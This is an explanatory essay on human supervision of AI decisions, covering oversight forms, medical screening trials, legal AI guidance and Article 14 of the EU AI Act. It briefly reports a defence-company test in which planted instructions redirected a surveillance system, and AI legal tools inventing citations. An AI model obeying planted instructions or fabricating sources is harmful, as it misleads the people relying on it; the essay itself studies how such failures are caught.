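# Human supervision of AI decisions before AI systems act on their own

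## What does it mean to supervise an AI's decisions, and why do many expect it to be temporary?

Human supervision of AI decisions means having people check, correct or stop what an AI system decides. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices, banks and software companies all do it. The checking can be as close as a physician signing every prescription or as light as an occasional review of a few hundred past cases. Many of the people who build and use these systems expect close checking to be temporary, with an organisation supervising a new system heavily at first and checking less as results accumulate. Others think some checking should never stop. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about words such as "autonomy", "oversight" and "control", which writers use to mean different things.

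### Assisted and autonomous decisions

Suppose a patient who has used the same blood-pressure tablet for two years asks her clinic for another three months' supply. The clinic can renew the prescription, refuse, or ask her to come in first. A decision is a choice among options like these that changes what happens next, in this case whether the pharmacy dispenses the tablets.

A decision is assisted if a physician makes it with an AI's recommendation or draft. It is autonomous if the AI's choice takes effect without a person approving that particular request, as in the prescription pilots in Utah. This distinction doesn't depend on how capable the software is. A simple rule that renews every prescription for patients seen within the past year decides autonomously, but a very capable model does not if a person must approve each of its proposals.

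Engineers describe the same arrangements by where the person stands relative to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person approves it, so the renewal waits until the physician signs. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches and can stop it. The clinic might hold each renewal for an hour before sending it to the pharmacy, while a physician checks the list and removes anything odd. With the human out of the loop, the renewal goes through with nobody watching. Someone may review last month's renewals, but by then it is too late to make any of them an assisted decision.

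Supervision can also come before, during or after the decision. Before the system handles any requests, the clinic can test it on old ones and set a list of drugs that it may renew. During operation, a physician approves renewals or watches the system. Afterwards, a reviewer can check all or a sample of the completed renewals, and patients can complain. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces data protection law within the EU's own institutions, treats real-time supervision as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still step in before the output does any harm.

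That depends on the person stepping in. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. For example, a physician might sign the renewal because the screen shows a green tick, without opening the blood results.

Automation bias makes the line between assisted and autonomous decisions less clear than the definitions suggest. The EDPS describes a risk-scoring tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their likelihood of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this and proposes a cautious default. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer (the organisation using it) should supervise it as though it were acting alone.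 This seems right as a working rule, though it leaves open how to tell when reliance has become heavy, since a careful reviewer would also follow recommendations often if they were usually good.

### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize policy writing for conflating "control" and "oversight", and they use "supervision" to cover both. They describe control as operational, taking place before or during the system's action to prevent failures. Oversight is a management or governance activity, or takes place after the fact, or both. It often works by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving people an incentive to avoid future ones.

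In the clinic, the list of permitted drugs and a hard limit on dose are controls. The monthly audit, the complaints procedure, the threat of a lawsuit and the medical director's power to end the programme are oversight. An alarm that goes off when the system suddenly renews twice as many prescriptions as usual is also oversight, of a preventive kind, but it can prevent harm only if somebody can then switch the system off. Manheim and Homewood's main practical point is that oversight meant to prevent harm must be backed by a control.

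The physician who approves each renewal is harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood discuss a factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. One can describe it as a single system that includes the inspector as part of the control, or as an automated line that a separate inspector oversees. They leave the choice to management, but insist that the organisation write down what the inspector is for and how the inspection achieves it. Similarly, a clinic that treats the physician's signature as general oversight may never check whether it stops bad renewals, which the clinic would have to show if the signature were a control.

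Each kind of supervision has preconditions. Control needs either limits that someone can spell out in advance or a person who can judge quickly enough in the moment. Software that governs a fuel injector runs too fast for human judgment, so engineers define its limits completely and leave people out. Oversight needs a reviewer who can recognise a failure. Manheim and Homewood distinguish reviewers who miss a failure because they are fallible from those who lack the understanding to spot that type of failure. A second review helps in the first case, but more review of the same sort adds nothing in the second. For example, three physicians re-reading a prescription renewal won't find a drug interaction that none of them has heard of.

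### Four stages that can be automated separately

The renewal, described so far as a single act by either a person or a machine, can be split into four functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lists them as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree within one system, from fully manual to fully automatic. Older research on automation often treated such an act as a whole and placed it on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, which ends at full automation.

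A clinic might divide the renewal like this:

| Stage | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Pulling the patient's record, recent blood pressure and kidney results; asking about side effects | The AI, with nobody checking |
| Analysing it | Comparing the dose with guidelines; looking for interactions and overdue tests | The AI, with nobody checking |
| Choosing | Renewing, refusing or asking the patient to come in | The physician, with the AI's recommendation in hand |
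| Acting | Sending the prescription to the pharmacy; telling the patient | The software, once the physician signs |

This system is autonomous at the first two stages and supervised at the third, so whether "the AI" is autonomous depends on the stage.

The split also shows a weakness in supervising only the choice. Suppose the record search misses a drug that another hospital prescribed last month. The physician sees a summary with no interactions and reasonably signs off based on it. The EDPS notes more generally that a recommendation includes intermediate steps the system has already taken. Manheim and Homewood trace many complaints about "levels of autonomy" to the same problem. These scales focus on deciding and acting, but the failures often lie in how the person came to understand the situation.

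*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) finds that automating information gathering, analysis and the carrying out of actions tends to bring more benefit, fewer problems and readier acceptance than automating the decision itself. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) cites evidence that automated gathering and analysis can improve on unaided human performance even when it is only 70% reliable. But it groups action with decision, because the benefit of automating either depends on people trusting the automation about as much as it deserves. The two papers may disagree because they mean different things by "action". Sending a prescription that a physician has just signed is clerical work, while letting software adjust something continuously as a person decides whether to rely on it requires much more judgment from that person.

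Parasuraman and colleagues also ranked the criteria for deciding how much to automate. The effect on the people involved comes first, since automation changes what they do and can impose new demands on them. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors are secondary. People who argue for reducing supervision of AI usually reverse that order and start with reliability.

### The expectation that supervision will shrink

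Many expect supervision to be temporary because people check a new system when nobody yet knows how often it errs. Checking produces a record, and if the record is good, further checking adds less and less safety for the same labour, so the deployer can cut it back. For AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions with tools, this idea is called graduated autonomy. An agent needs fewer approvals only after it has performed reliably.

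For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior software practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including telecommunications, defence, banking, government and aviation. Nearly all said a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. A consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles for the energy industry said that people must be in the loop at the start, and that as confidence grows "we can incrementally release the human".

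The accounts of these eighteen people show that the expectation extends to fields where errors have serious consequences. Because the participants were found largely through the researchers' own networks and are so few, their accounts cannot show that the shift is safe or that it will happen. They also suggest a motive for the shift other than trust in AI. Several participants reported that people have to validate AI output, and that this work is growing faster than their capacity to do it. An organisation in that position will feel pressure to check less, however reliable the AI has been.

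In medicine, *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a version with three levels. At the lowest level, the system only watches and raises alerts. At the middle level, it makes recommendations that people review. At the highest, it takes a limited direct part in clinical operations, in clearly defined uses. A system moves up only on accumulated evidence. The paper does not report a trial of the scheme, and its authors include staff of a company called healthPrecision. The scheme is stricter than the general expectation that supervision will be temporary, because supervision continues even at the highest level.

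### The supervised trainee

This view of AI supervision draws on how junior professionals are trained. A newly qualified doctor proposes a treatment and a senior colleague countersigns it. After some months the senior reviews only the difficult cases, and eventually the junior practises alone. Practitioners make the same comparison. One interviewed by Bosch and colleagues called generative AI "a genius junior engineer", and another treats it as a junior developer. But they meant this as a warning. The genius junior needs constant validation because nobody can tell in advance which of its outputs will be wrong.

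The training of doctors works as a model because a junior doctor's record on observed cases is some evidence of how they will handle unobserved ones. The same person, with much the same knowledge and habits, will treat the next patient. If a junior has a blind spot, it harms only that junior's patients, and other doctors have different blind spots. Juniors can also usually tell when a case is beyond their ability, and they ask for help.

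Unlike a and human professional's errors, an AI system's errors are copied everywhere it runs. Suppose a physician and an AI system share a gap in knowledge that causes one bad prescription renewal in a thousand. The physician, who handles 2,000 renewals a year, makes two bad ones. The system, which handles two million, makes 2,000, and they occur at the same time in every clinic that uses it. Something similar happened in 2020, when England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Disadvantaged students fared worst, and the harm spread well beyond the single classroom that one teacher with a harsh view of them would have affected.

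The system can also change overnight, whereas a junior doctor who was competent on Friday is still competent on Monday. If the developer replaces the model behind the renewal system over the weekend, the clinic's year of good results describes software that it no longer runs. For this reason, an automotive architect in the study by Bosch and colleagues plans to collect safety evidence across the next four or five software releases, since checking one release once doesn't provide enough evidence. Outsiders can change a system as well. In an internal test at a defence company, planted instructions caused a surveillance system to talk about puppies instead of ships, and the only available fix was a full reset that erased everything it had learned.

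A deployer also cannot assume that the system will pass uncertain cases to a person. The EDPS warns that software may register high uncertainty and continue anyway if nobody has built a mechanism for this escalation.

Some of the differences favour the AI. A clinic can test it on ten thousand old requests before using it with patients, which would be impractical with a junior doctor, and a correction spreads as widely as an error does. The comparison is therefore still partly valid, but a clinic can't assume that an AI system will keep behaving well because it has so far. Evidence of good conduct applies to a particular version doing a particular job, and a change in either puts part of that evidence in doubt.

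Supervisors start out as juniors, so giving trainees' work to AI may also leave organisations short of people who can judge whether AI systems are ready to act on their own. Practitioners told Bosch and colleagues that AI tools make senior engineers more productive, while juniors, who lack the understanding to validate the output, become less effective.

### The view that some supervision should be permanent

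Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should ever build fully autonomous general AI systems. Manheim and Homewood, who report the argument, give a technical reason to take it seriously, which is that control theory requires a known system and sufficient feedback. If the context keeps changing, or nothing limits what the system may do, nobody can specify in advance the limits that would keep it safe. A good track record doesn't solve this problem, because it covers situations that have already come up.

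The reason applies most strongly to general systems with open-ended powers, and much less to a system that renews blood-pressure prescriptions. A clinic can list the drugs and doses the system may renew and the test results that must be on file, and block everything else. Such a list may not capture enough of what a physician notices, but people can investigate that drug by drug.

Others defend permanent supervision for reasons other than risks that nobody can bound. In a 2020 essay hosted by STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the ladder of automation because it represents only situations in which more automation must mean less human control. If a designer can have plenty of both, progress doesn't require giving up control. Another position is that certain decisions belong to people however rarely a machine errs. The defence practitioner interviewed by Bosch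 and colleagues, for example, works under a national law that requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do. He added that he would expect the law to change quickly in an active conflict.

People who want permanent supervision still have to say what kind they want. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person in the loop may only tick a box in a process that was never designed to use their judgment, and keeping that person there forever would protect nobody. The scheme of Zabolotnii and colleagues points to an alternative in which the system gains some freedom to act while supervision continues. The clinic, for example, could stop requiring a signature on each routine renewal but keep the closed list of drugs, the audits and the power to switch the system off. Many who call supervision temporary could accept this, as could some who call it permanent, though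 they would still disagree about the signature.

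## What forms does supervision take in professions and public institutions?

A clinic can stop signing every renewal and still check them. Professions and public bodies supervise decisions in at least seven ways, from approving each one to hearing complaints afterward. These methods differ in who acts first, what the reviewer sees and what happens if the reviewer does nothing, and these differences largely determine which errors each method can catch.

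| Form | Who acts first | What the reviewer sees | If the reviewer does nothing | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | The AI proposes | The case and the AI's proposal | The case waits | Anything wrong that the file or its sources reveal | Omissions, and errors that the proposal makes look right |
| Independent second reading | The AI and a person, separately | The case without the AI's answer | The case waits | Errors that only one of the two makes | Errors that both make |
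| Time window for veto | The AI | Pending decisions, often as a list | The decision takes effect | Errors that stand out quickly | Errors that take longer to find than the window allows |
| Escalation of flagged cases | The AI sorts the cases | Only the flagged cases | Flagged cases wait and the rest go through | Errors in cases that a rule or a doubt picks out | Confident mistakes |
| Retrospective review | The AI | Completed decisions, sometimes with their results | The decision stands | Patterns, and errors that later events reveal | Nothing in principle, but often too late to prevent harm |
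| Sampling audit | The AI | A chosen share of completed decisions | The decision stands | Common errors | Rare errors, and most individual ones |
| Review on appeal | The AI | The case as the affected person contests it | The decision usually stands | Errors that people notice and dispute | Errors in a person's favour, and those that nobody disputes |

Forms of supervision differ in what happens when the reviewer is busy or ill and does nothing. If each decision needs approval, a backlog builds up and somebody will notice it, whereas with a veto window every decision goes through. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) call this the crucial distinction in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. A supervisor may override a system, but an approval is part of the decision itself. They also expect one organisation to run several forms at once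 or to switch between them.

### Approval of each decision

Lawyers have detailed rules for approving AI work, partly because they were already responsible for documents that other people drafted. In the United States, Rule 3.3 of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbids a lawyer to make a false statement of fact or law to a court. Generative AI makes that easy to do by accident, because it can cite cases that don't exist and give them plausible names and quotations.

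The bar associations and courts that issued guidance in 2026 mostly applied this old duty to the new tools. California's State Bar replaced its 2023 guidance, and the responsible attorney should now personally read and verify every citation in a court paper, according to Mondaq's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance On AI Use*. The new guidance also covers AI agents that can prepare pleadings or handle client intake without continuous prompting. National Law Review's *Alabama’s New AI Ethical Guidance and Its Impact on Legal Departments* (2026) explains that Alabama's State Bar treats AI much like a non-lawyer assistant whose supervising lawyer remains fully responsible. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, include a guideline on diligence and verification.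 New York's courts issued their own guide for attorneys that month. It requires lawyers to verify every citation and record that they did so, but not to disclose that they used AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

Verifying a citation means checking what the case says as well as whether it exists. Mondaq's article cites a March 2025 Stanford study that found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The tools have changed since, so the rates may be out of date, but the types of error are still relevant. Some answers cited a real case for a proposition it never discussed, or gave as the court's holding an argument that the court had rejected. A lawyer can find a fabricated case in a minute by looking it up, but has to read a real case to find out that it was misdescribed.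 Even a lawyer who reads every cited case may miss a leading precedent that the tool left out, since nothing in the draft points to it.

Lawyers disagree about whether experience with an AI tool can justify checking its output less. In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association said that lawyers may not have to check a tool's output as closely if it was built for legal practice or does a narrow job such as brainstorming, especially if their own past use of it gives them good grounds to trust it. Mississippi's bar copied the passage. National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues that this is wrong because developers keep changing the models, so last week's experience may not predict today's reliability.

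The critic seems right about case citations. More than three times out of four, a tool that invents one citation in 200 would produce 50 citations without inventing any, so a lawyer's good experience with it is weak evidence. Checking also takes little effort compared with the harm a false citation can do. The Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal and imposed more than $17,000 in sanctions over a brief that relied on nonexistent authorities. The ABA's position is easier to defend when the tool is used to generate ideas, because the lawyer will research the promising ones before using them in court.

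Courts have also added their own checks. National Law Review's *Citation Not Found* sorts the rules of individual judges in New York County into three groups. A few judges restrict AI use, for example by banning it during virtual hearings. Others require lawyers to disclose which tool they used and for which parts of a document. The most common rule requires a lawyer to certify either that no AI was used or that someone reviewed its output for accuracy. Disclosure helps the judge see which parts to check, and certification mainly makes it harder for the lawyer to plead ignorance later, but someone still has to read the document.

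The same article describes a federal case in Mississippi in which lawyers on both sides had filed hallucinated citations. The judge sanctioned all four lawyers, cancelled the trial and barred two of them from that court for two years. Lawyers normally have a strong incentive to look up the cases their opponents cite, so adversarial litigation should work as a second check, but here both sides had the same weakness. Cases like this prove that approval can fail, but not how often it does, because nobody counts the false citations that went unnoticed or the ones that lawyers caught in time.

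Nobody countersigns a judgment before it takes effect, even if the judge used AI to prepare it. The judiciary of England and Wales issued guidance in December 2023, revised in 2025, under which judges are personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name. They may use AI for tasks such as summarising long texts, but are advised not to use it for legal analysis or for research they can't verify independently. Judges generally don't have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. So if an AI summary leaves out an awkward piece of evidence and the judge doesn't return to the original, an appeal court will see the judge's reasons but not the summary that shaped them.

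### Independent second reading

A lawyer who approves an AI's draft has already seen its answer, which can influence what the lawyer looks for. An independent second reading avoids this because the person and the AI examine the case separately. If they disagree, someone else decides.

Even without AI, two specialists in Sweden, Germany and Britain ordinarily read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, because one may see a cancer that the other misses. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI served as a third reader alongside two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. Any scan that the AI scored above a preset threshold went to a consensus conference, where specialists discuss doubtful scans, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

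Because the AI and the radiologists read the same scans, the researchers could compare different teams. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that replacing one of the two radiologists with AI gave a cancer detection rate 1.04 times that of two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI alone had a rate 0.98 times that of two radiologists (0.93 to 1.04). Both results were "non-inferior", meaning they ruled out a loss larger than a margin fixed in advance.

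When a person and an AI read each case independently, the person still has to do the whole reading. This arrangement saves labour where the AI replaces one of two people, as in European screening, but not in a clinic where a single physician handles each renewal. It also doesn't catch errors that both readers make, such as missing a cancer that doesn't show on the image.

### One radiologist or two: the MASAI trial

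The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a different arrangement, in which an AI risk score determined how many radiologists read each scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national screening programme to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI group, one radiologist read each scan scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read each scan scored as high risk. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings, so their readings were not independent of it.

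Radiologists read every scan and decided, with the AI's help, which women to call back. But the AI decided without anyone's approval whether a scan went to one reader or two, and this autonomous step reduced the workload. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans went to a single reader. If the other 10% went to two, the average would fall from 2 readings per scan to 1.1, a cut of 45%, which is very close to the 44.2% fall in reading workload that the trial measured.

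The AI group did at least as well on the measures reported so far. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a relative increase of about 29%. A higher share of the women called back in the AI group had cancer.

A single reader could find more cancers at screening and still miss more, so the latest follow-up counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference could easily be chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio runs from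 0.65 to 1.18. The result is therefore also compatible with a rise of up to 18%, which is just within the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate.

The trial also reported higher sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, at 80.5% in the AI group against 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures can be calculated from the rates per 1,000 women. In the control group, screening found 5.0 cancers and 1.76 appeared later, which gives 74%. In the AI group, screening found 6.4 and 1.55 appeared later, which gives just over 80%. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women, and the rest from the 0.2 fewer that appeared later.

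Some of those extra cancers may be dangerous ones that doctors caught years early. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused illness. As Sánchez points out, MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is still unusually good evidence that an institution can reduce human review without an obvious loss, since few other forms of AI supervision have been tested in a randomised trial of this size. But no group had both AI support and two radiologists for every scan, so we can't tell from the trial what the second reader would have added once the first had the AI's help. The AI may have improved the first reading enough to hide the loss from dropping the second.

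A larger British trial, EDITH, may separate some of these effects. Nearly 700,000 women will take part at 30 sites over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, describes three arrangements that each centre will use. One is standard reading by two experts. In another, the AI checks the scan after an expert has read it, looking for cancers the expert missed. In the third, the AI reads the scan first and reports whether the likelihood of cancer is high or low.

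### A time window for veto

With a veto window, the AI's decision takes effect after a set period unless someone stops it, as in the clinic that holds each renewal for an hour. This suits work where waiting for approval would do more harm than an occasional error. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend it for predictive maintenance and steady operation of infrastructure, where the system is stable but might misread a physical anomaly. They want approval beforehand for restoring service after a failure, because a mistake could cause serious physical, social or environmental harm. Balancing the load on a power grid can take milliseconds, which leaves no time for a veto, so engineers have to build in limits as they do for a fuel injector.

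A supervisor needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The EDPS uses the case to argue that human judgment helps in unforeseen situations only if the operator has enough time to react and an interface that supports it. A driver formally supervising the car may have only a few seconds. Renewals allow much more time, but the reviewer may have dozens to get through in an hour.

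Veto records are also hard to interpret. If a physician vetoes nothing all month, the renewals may have been fine, or the physician may not have looked. The clinic could find out by recording which cases the physician opened, or by having a colleague check some of the renewals that went through.

### Escalation of flagged cases

Escalation takes less labour than full review because the reviewer sees only part of the caseload. A case goes to a human if a rule requires it, the confidence score is low or the person affected asks for it, and the rest go through. The EDPS gives the example of an automated system for welfare claims, which should pass a claim to an official if the income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or if there are signs of hardship that the documents don't show.

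A weakness of having people review only the cases an AI system refers to them is that they never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes, in which an AI system looked for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, without a specialist re-reading the images. It met the targets the trial had set in advance for the US regulator, with a sensitivity of 87.2%. If a clinic sent only the positive results to a specialist, the specialist would never see about one in eight patients with the disease. Lowering the threshold for a positive result would catch more of these patients but also refer more healthy people. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of alerts can overwhelm operators, delaying their responses and leading them to misinterpret information.

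The Dutch childcare benefit scandal shows how escalation can harm the people whose cases get flagged. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays the benefit, used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials manually checked the highest-scoring ones. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials were not told why an application had scored high. They therefore had a reason to suspect the applicant but could not check whether the suspicion was fair.

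Over the years the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded that they repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only one cause, because the authority also applied the law so strictly that a small paperwork mistake could cost a family its whole benefit for the year. Even a caseworker who knew everything about the score would still have worked under that policy.

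In the Dutch system, an official reviewed the risky cases, and the software didn't refuse anyone's claim by itself. This formally met the demands of supporters of human review, but the official had no specific statement to check. A "high risk" label only gives an official a reason to search generally for something wrong, whereas a statement such as "the declared income is €4,000 below the tax record" can be confirmed or refuted, perhaps with one phone call to the parent. The EDPS similarly recommends that systems give a clear rationale and a confidence score for each decision.

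An institution that investigates only flagged cases also has trouble discovering that its flags are bad. Investigators who look hard at one group will find mistakes there, which seem to confirm the model, while similar mistakes elsewhere go unseen. Sending officials a random selection of unflagged cases as well, without telling them which cases were flagged, would allow a fair comparison.

### Review after the decision

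Some errors are impossible to detect on the day of the decision, even for a careful reviewer. Two radiologists may both clear a scan correctly by the standards of their profession, and the woman may still develop cancer a year later. Retrospective review can compare decisions with later outcomes, as the MASAI trial did with interval cancers, but it is slow. The last women joined the trial in December 2022 and the interval-cancer results came out in January 2026, by which time a hospital might well be using newer software.

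Retrospective review works best when a mistake can be reversed. A benefits office that wrongly refuses a claim can pay the arrears, though the family may have missed its rent in the meantime. A hospital can't undo a harmful prescription once the patient has taken it, but the review can still protect later patients if whoever finds a pattern of errors has the power to change the system.

A sampling audit applies the same check to a share of decisions. A random sample gives an estimate of how often the system errs across the whole caseload, while a targeted sample concentrates on cases where an error would be serious. An audit of 5% of decisions leaves the other 95% unexamined, so neither kind corrects many errors directly. Small audits are also poor at detecting rare faults. If a renewal system makes ten dangerous errors among 10,000 decisions a month, a random 5% sample would contain none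 of them in about six months out of ten. Audits therefore often accompany other forms of supervision. National Law Review's article on Alabama's guidance advises companies to build documented human review into autonomous systems, such as customer service agents, and to audit the systems' activity regularly.

On appeal, the person affected by the decision starts the review. This can bring in information that no internal reviewer had, since a claimant knows that she lost her job in March even if the database doesn't show it. EU data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, but they can use it only if they know there is something to contest, and the EDPS notes that they may not be aware that a system decided their case. People who benefit from a mistake have no reason to complain, and others lack the time, money or confidence to do so.

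Appeals are also designed for exceptions, and they cope badly with an error that affects many people at once. In 2020, England's grading algorithm marked down so many students that case-by-case appeals could hardly have dealt with them all in the weeks before university places filled up. According to the EDPS, the External Advisory Group set up by Ofqual, the exams regulator, could examine the method itself but had no power to change how Ofqual applied it. The EDPS also reports that the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. After public protests, the government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days.

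### What checking costs

The lighter forms miss more, but institutions move towards them because they take less labour. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a month and a proper review takes six minutes. Reviewing every decision would take 1,000 hours, which is nearly seven full-time reviewers working about 150 hours a month each. Reviewing a 5% sample would take 50 hours, a third of one reviewer's month. Escalating 10% of cases and sampling 5% of the rest would take 145 hours.

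A veto window seems to take less staff time than approval only because decisions take effect even if no one has examined them. If 10,000 decisions arrive over 150 working hours, reviewers receive about 67 an hour. One person who spends six minutes on each can examine ten an hour, so the other 57 take effect unexamined.

Full review also becomes harder to justify as the system improves. Suppose an office spends 1,000 hours reviewing 10,000 decisions, 1% of which are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They catch 80 errors, at 12.5 hours each. If a better model lowers the error rate to 0.1%, the same 1,000 hours catch only eight errors, at 125 hours each. Whether the reviewers could do more good elsewhere depends on how much harm each error does. It is much easier to justify spending 125 hours to stop a fatal prescription than to correct a small overpayment.

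In some fields there aren't enough qualified staff to hire, whatever the budget. British radiology is one of them. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* reports that the health service invited 2.75 million women for breast screening in 2024/25 and that around 70% attended. At two readings each, that comes to roughly 3.9 million readings a year, and a saving as large as MASAI's would remove about 1.7 million of them. The Royal College of Radiologists told LBC that it expects over 20% of breast radiologists to retire by 2030. This shortage is a good reason to test lighter review, but it isn't evidence that the AI performs well.

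Garfield.Law, an English law firm that uses AI to recover small debts, started by having a person check every output and planned to later check only a sample.

An office can also cut costs without changing the form of supervision. If its reviewers spend one minute on each decision instead of six, approving all 10,000 takes 167 hours instead of 1,000. The office can still truthfully tell the public that a person approves every decision, and people would need to see the time records to know how much less the reviewers check.

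## What does the law require the human to do?

Having a person approve every decision may not satisfy the law if reviewers spend only one minute on each case. The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates how companies build risky systems and what the people overseeing them must be able to do. Data protection law in the EU and the UK focuses more on whether a person really made the decision, and it gives the people affected certain rights if nobody did. California will soon apply a similar idea to firing. None of these laws specifies how long a review must take or what share of mistakes a reviewer must catch.

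### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of how they are used in areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and migration. Others are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of the AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

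Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Under the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. The overseer's job is therefore wider than catching wrong answers. For example, a hiring tool could predict job performance accurately and still discriminate unlawfully.

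Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do. The examples below involve a hypothetical official in a benefits office that uses AI to assess claims.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
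|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | She knows that it performs poorly on self-employed claimants, and notices when refusals double in a week |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | She realises that she has accepted forty recommendations without opening a file |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 ranks a claim against others and doesn't mean an 80% chance of fraud |
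| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She pays a claim that it recommended refusing |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She switches it off, and pending claims go to officials instead of lapsing |

The provider has to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about every row.

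Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Point (d) includes reversing an output, which someone can do afterwards, so the article allows a high-risk system to decide autonomously as long as people can monitor, overrule and stop it. The article also doesn't provide for oversight to end once a system has a good record. A provider could argue from paragraph 3 that a safer system needs lighter measures, but some oversight would have to remain.

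### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on a street camera with a database of faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Verification by two people is still a weaker check than the independent second reading in breast screening, where the radiologists don't see the AI's answer, because both verifiers know which match the system has proposed. If two faces look very alike, both verifiers may make the same mistake. The word "separately" at least rules out one person countersigning what the other has already confirmed.

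The requirement also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the people with the most to lose may have only one person verify the match.

### The deployer's duty, and when the duties begin

Article 26(2), as Laux and Ruschemeier quote it, requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". Arguably, an official lacks the authority if they need a manager's permission to overturn a recommendation, and lacks the support if they have only a minute to review each file.

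These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the wording of Article 14. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the rules will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

The delay also gives Europe's standards bodies more time to finish prEN 18229-1, a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally recognises a final standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Without one, each provider has to work out for itself what it takes for an overseer to "properly understand" a system.

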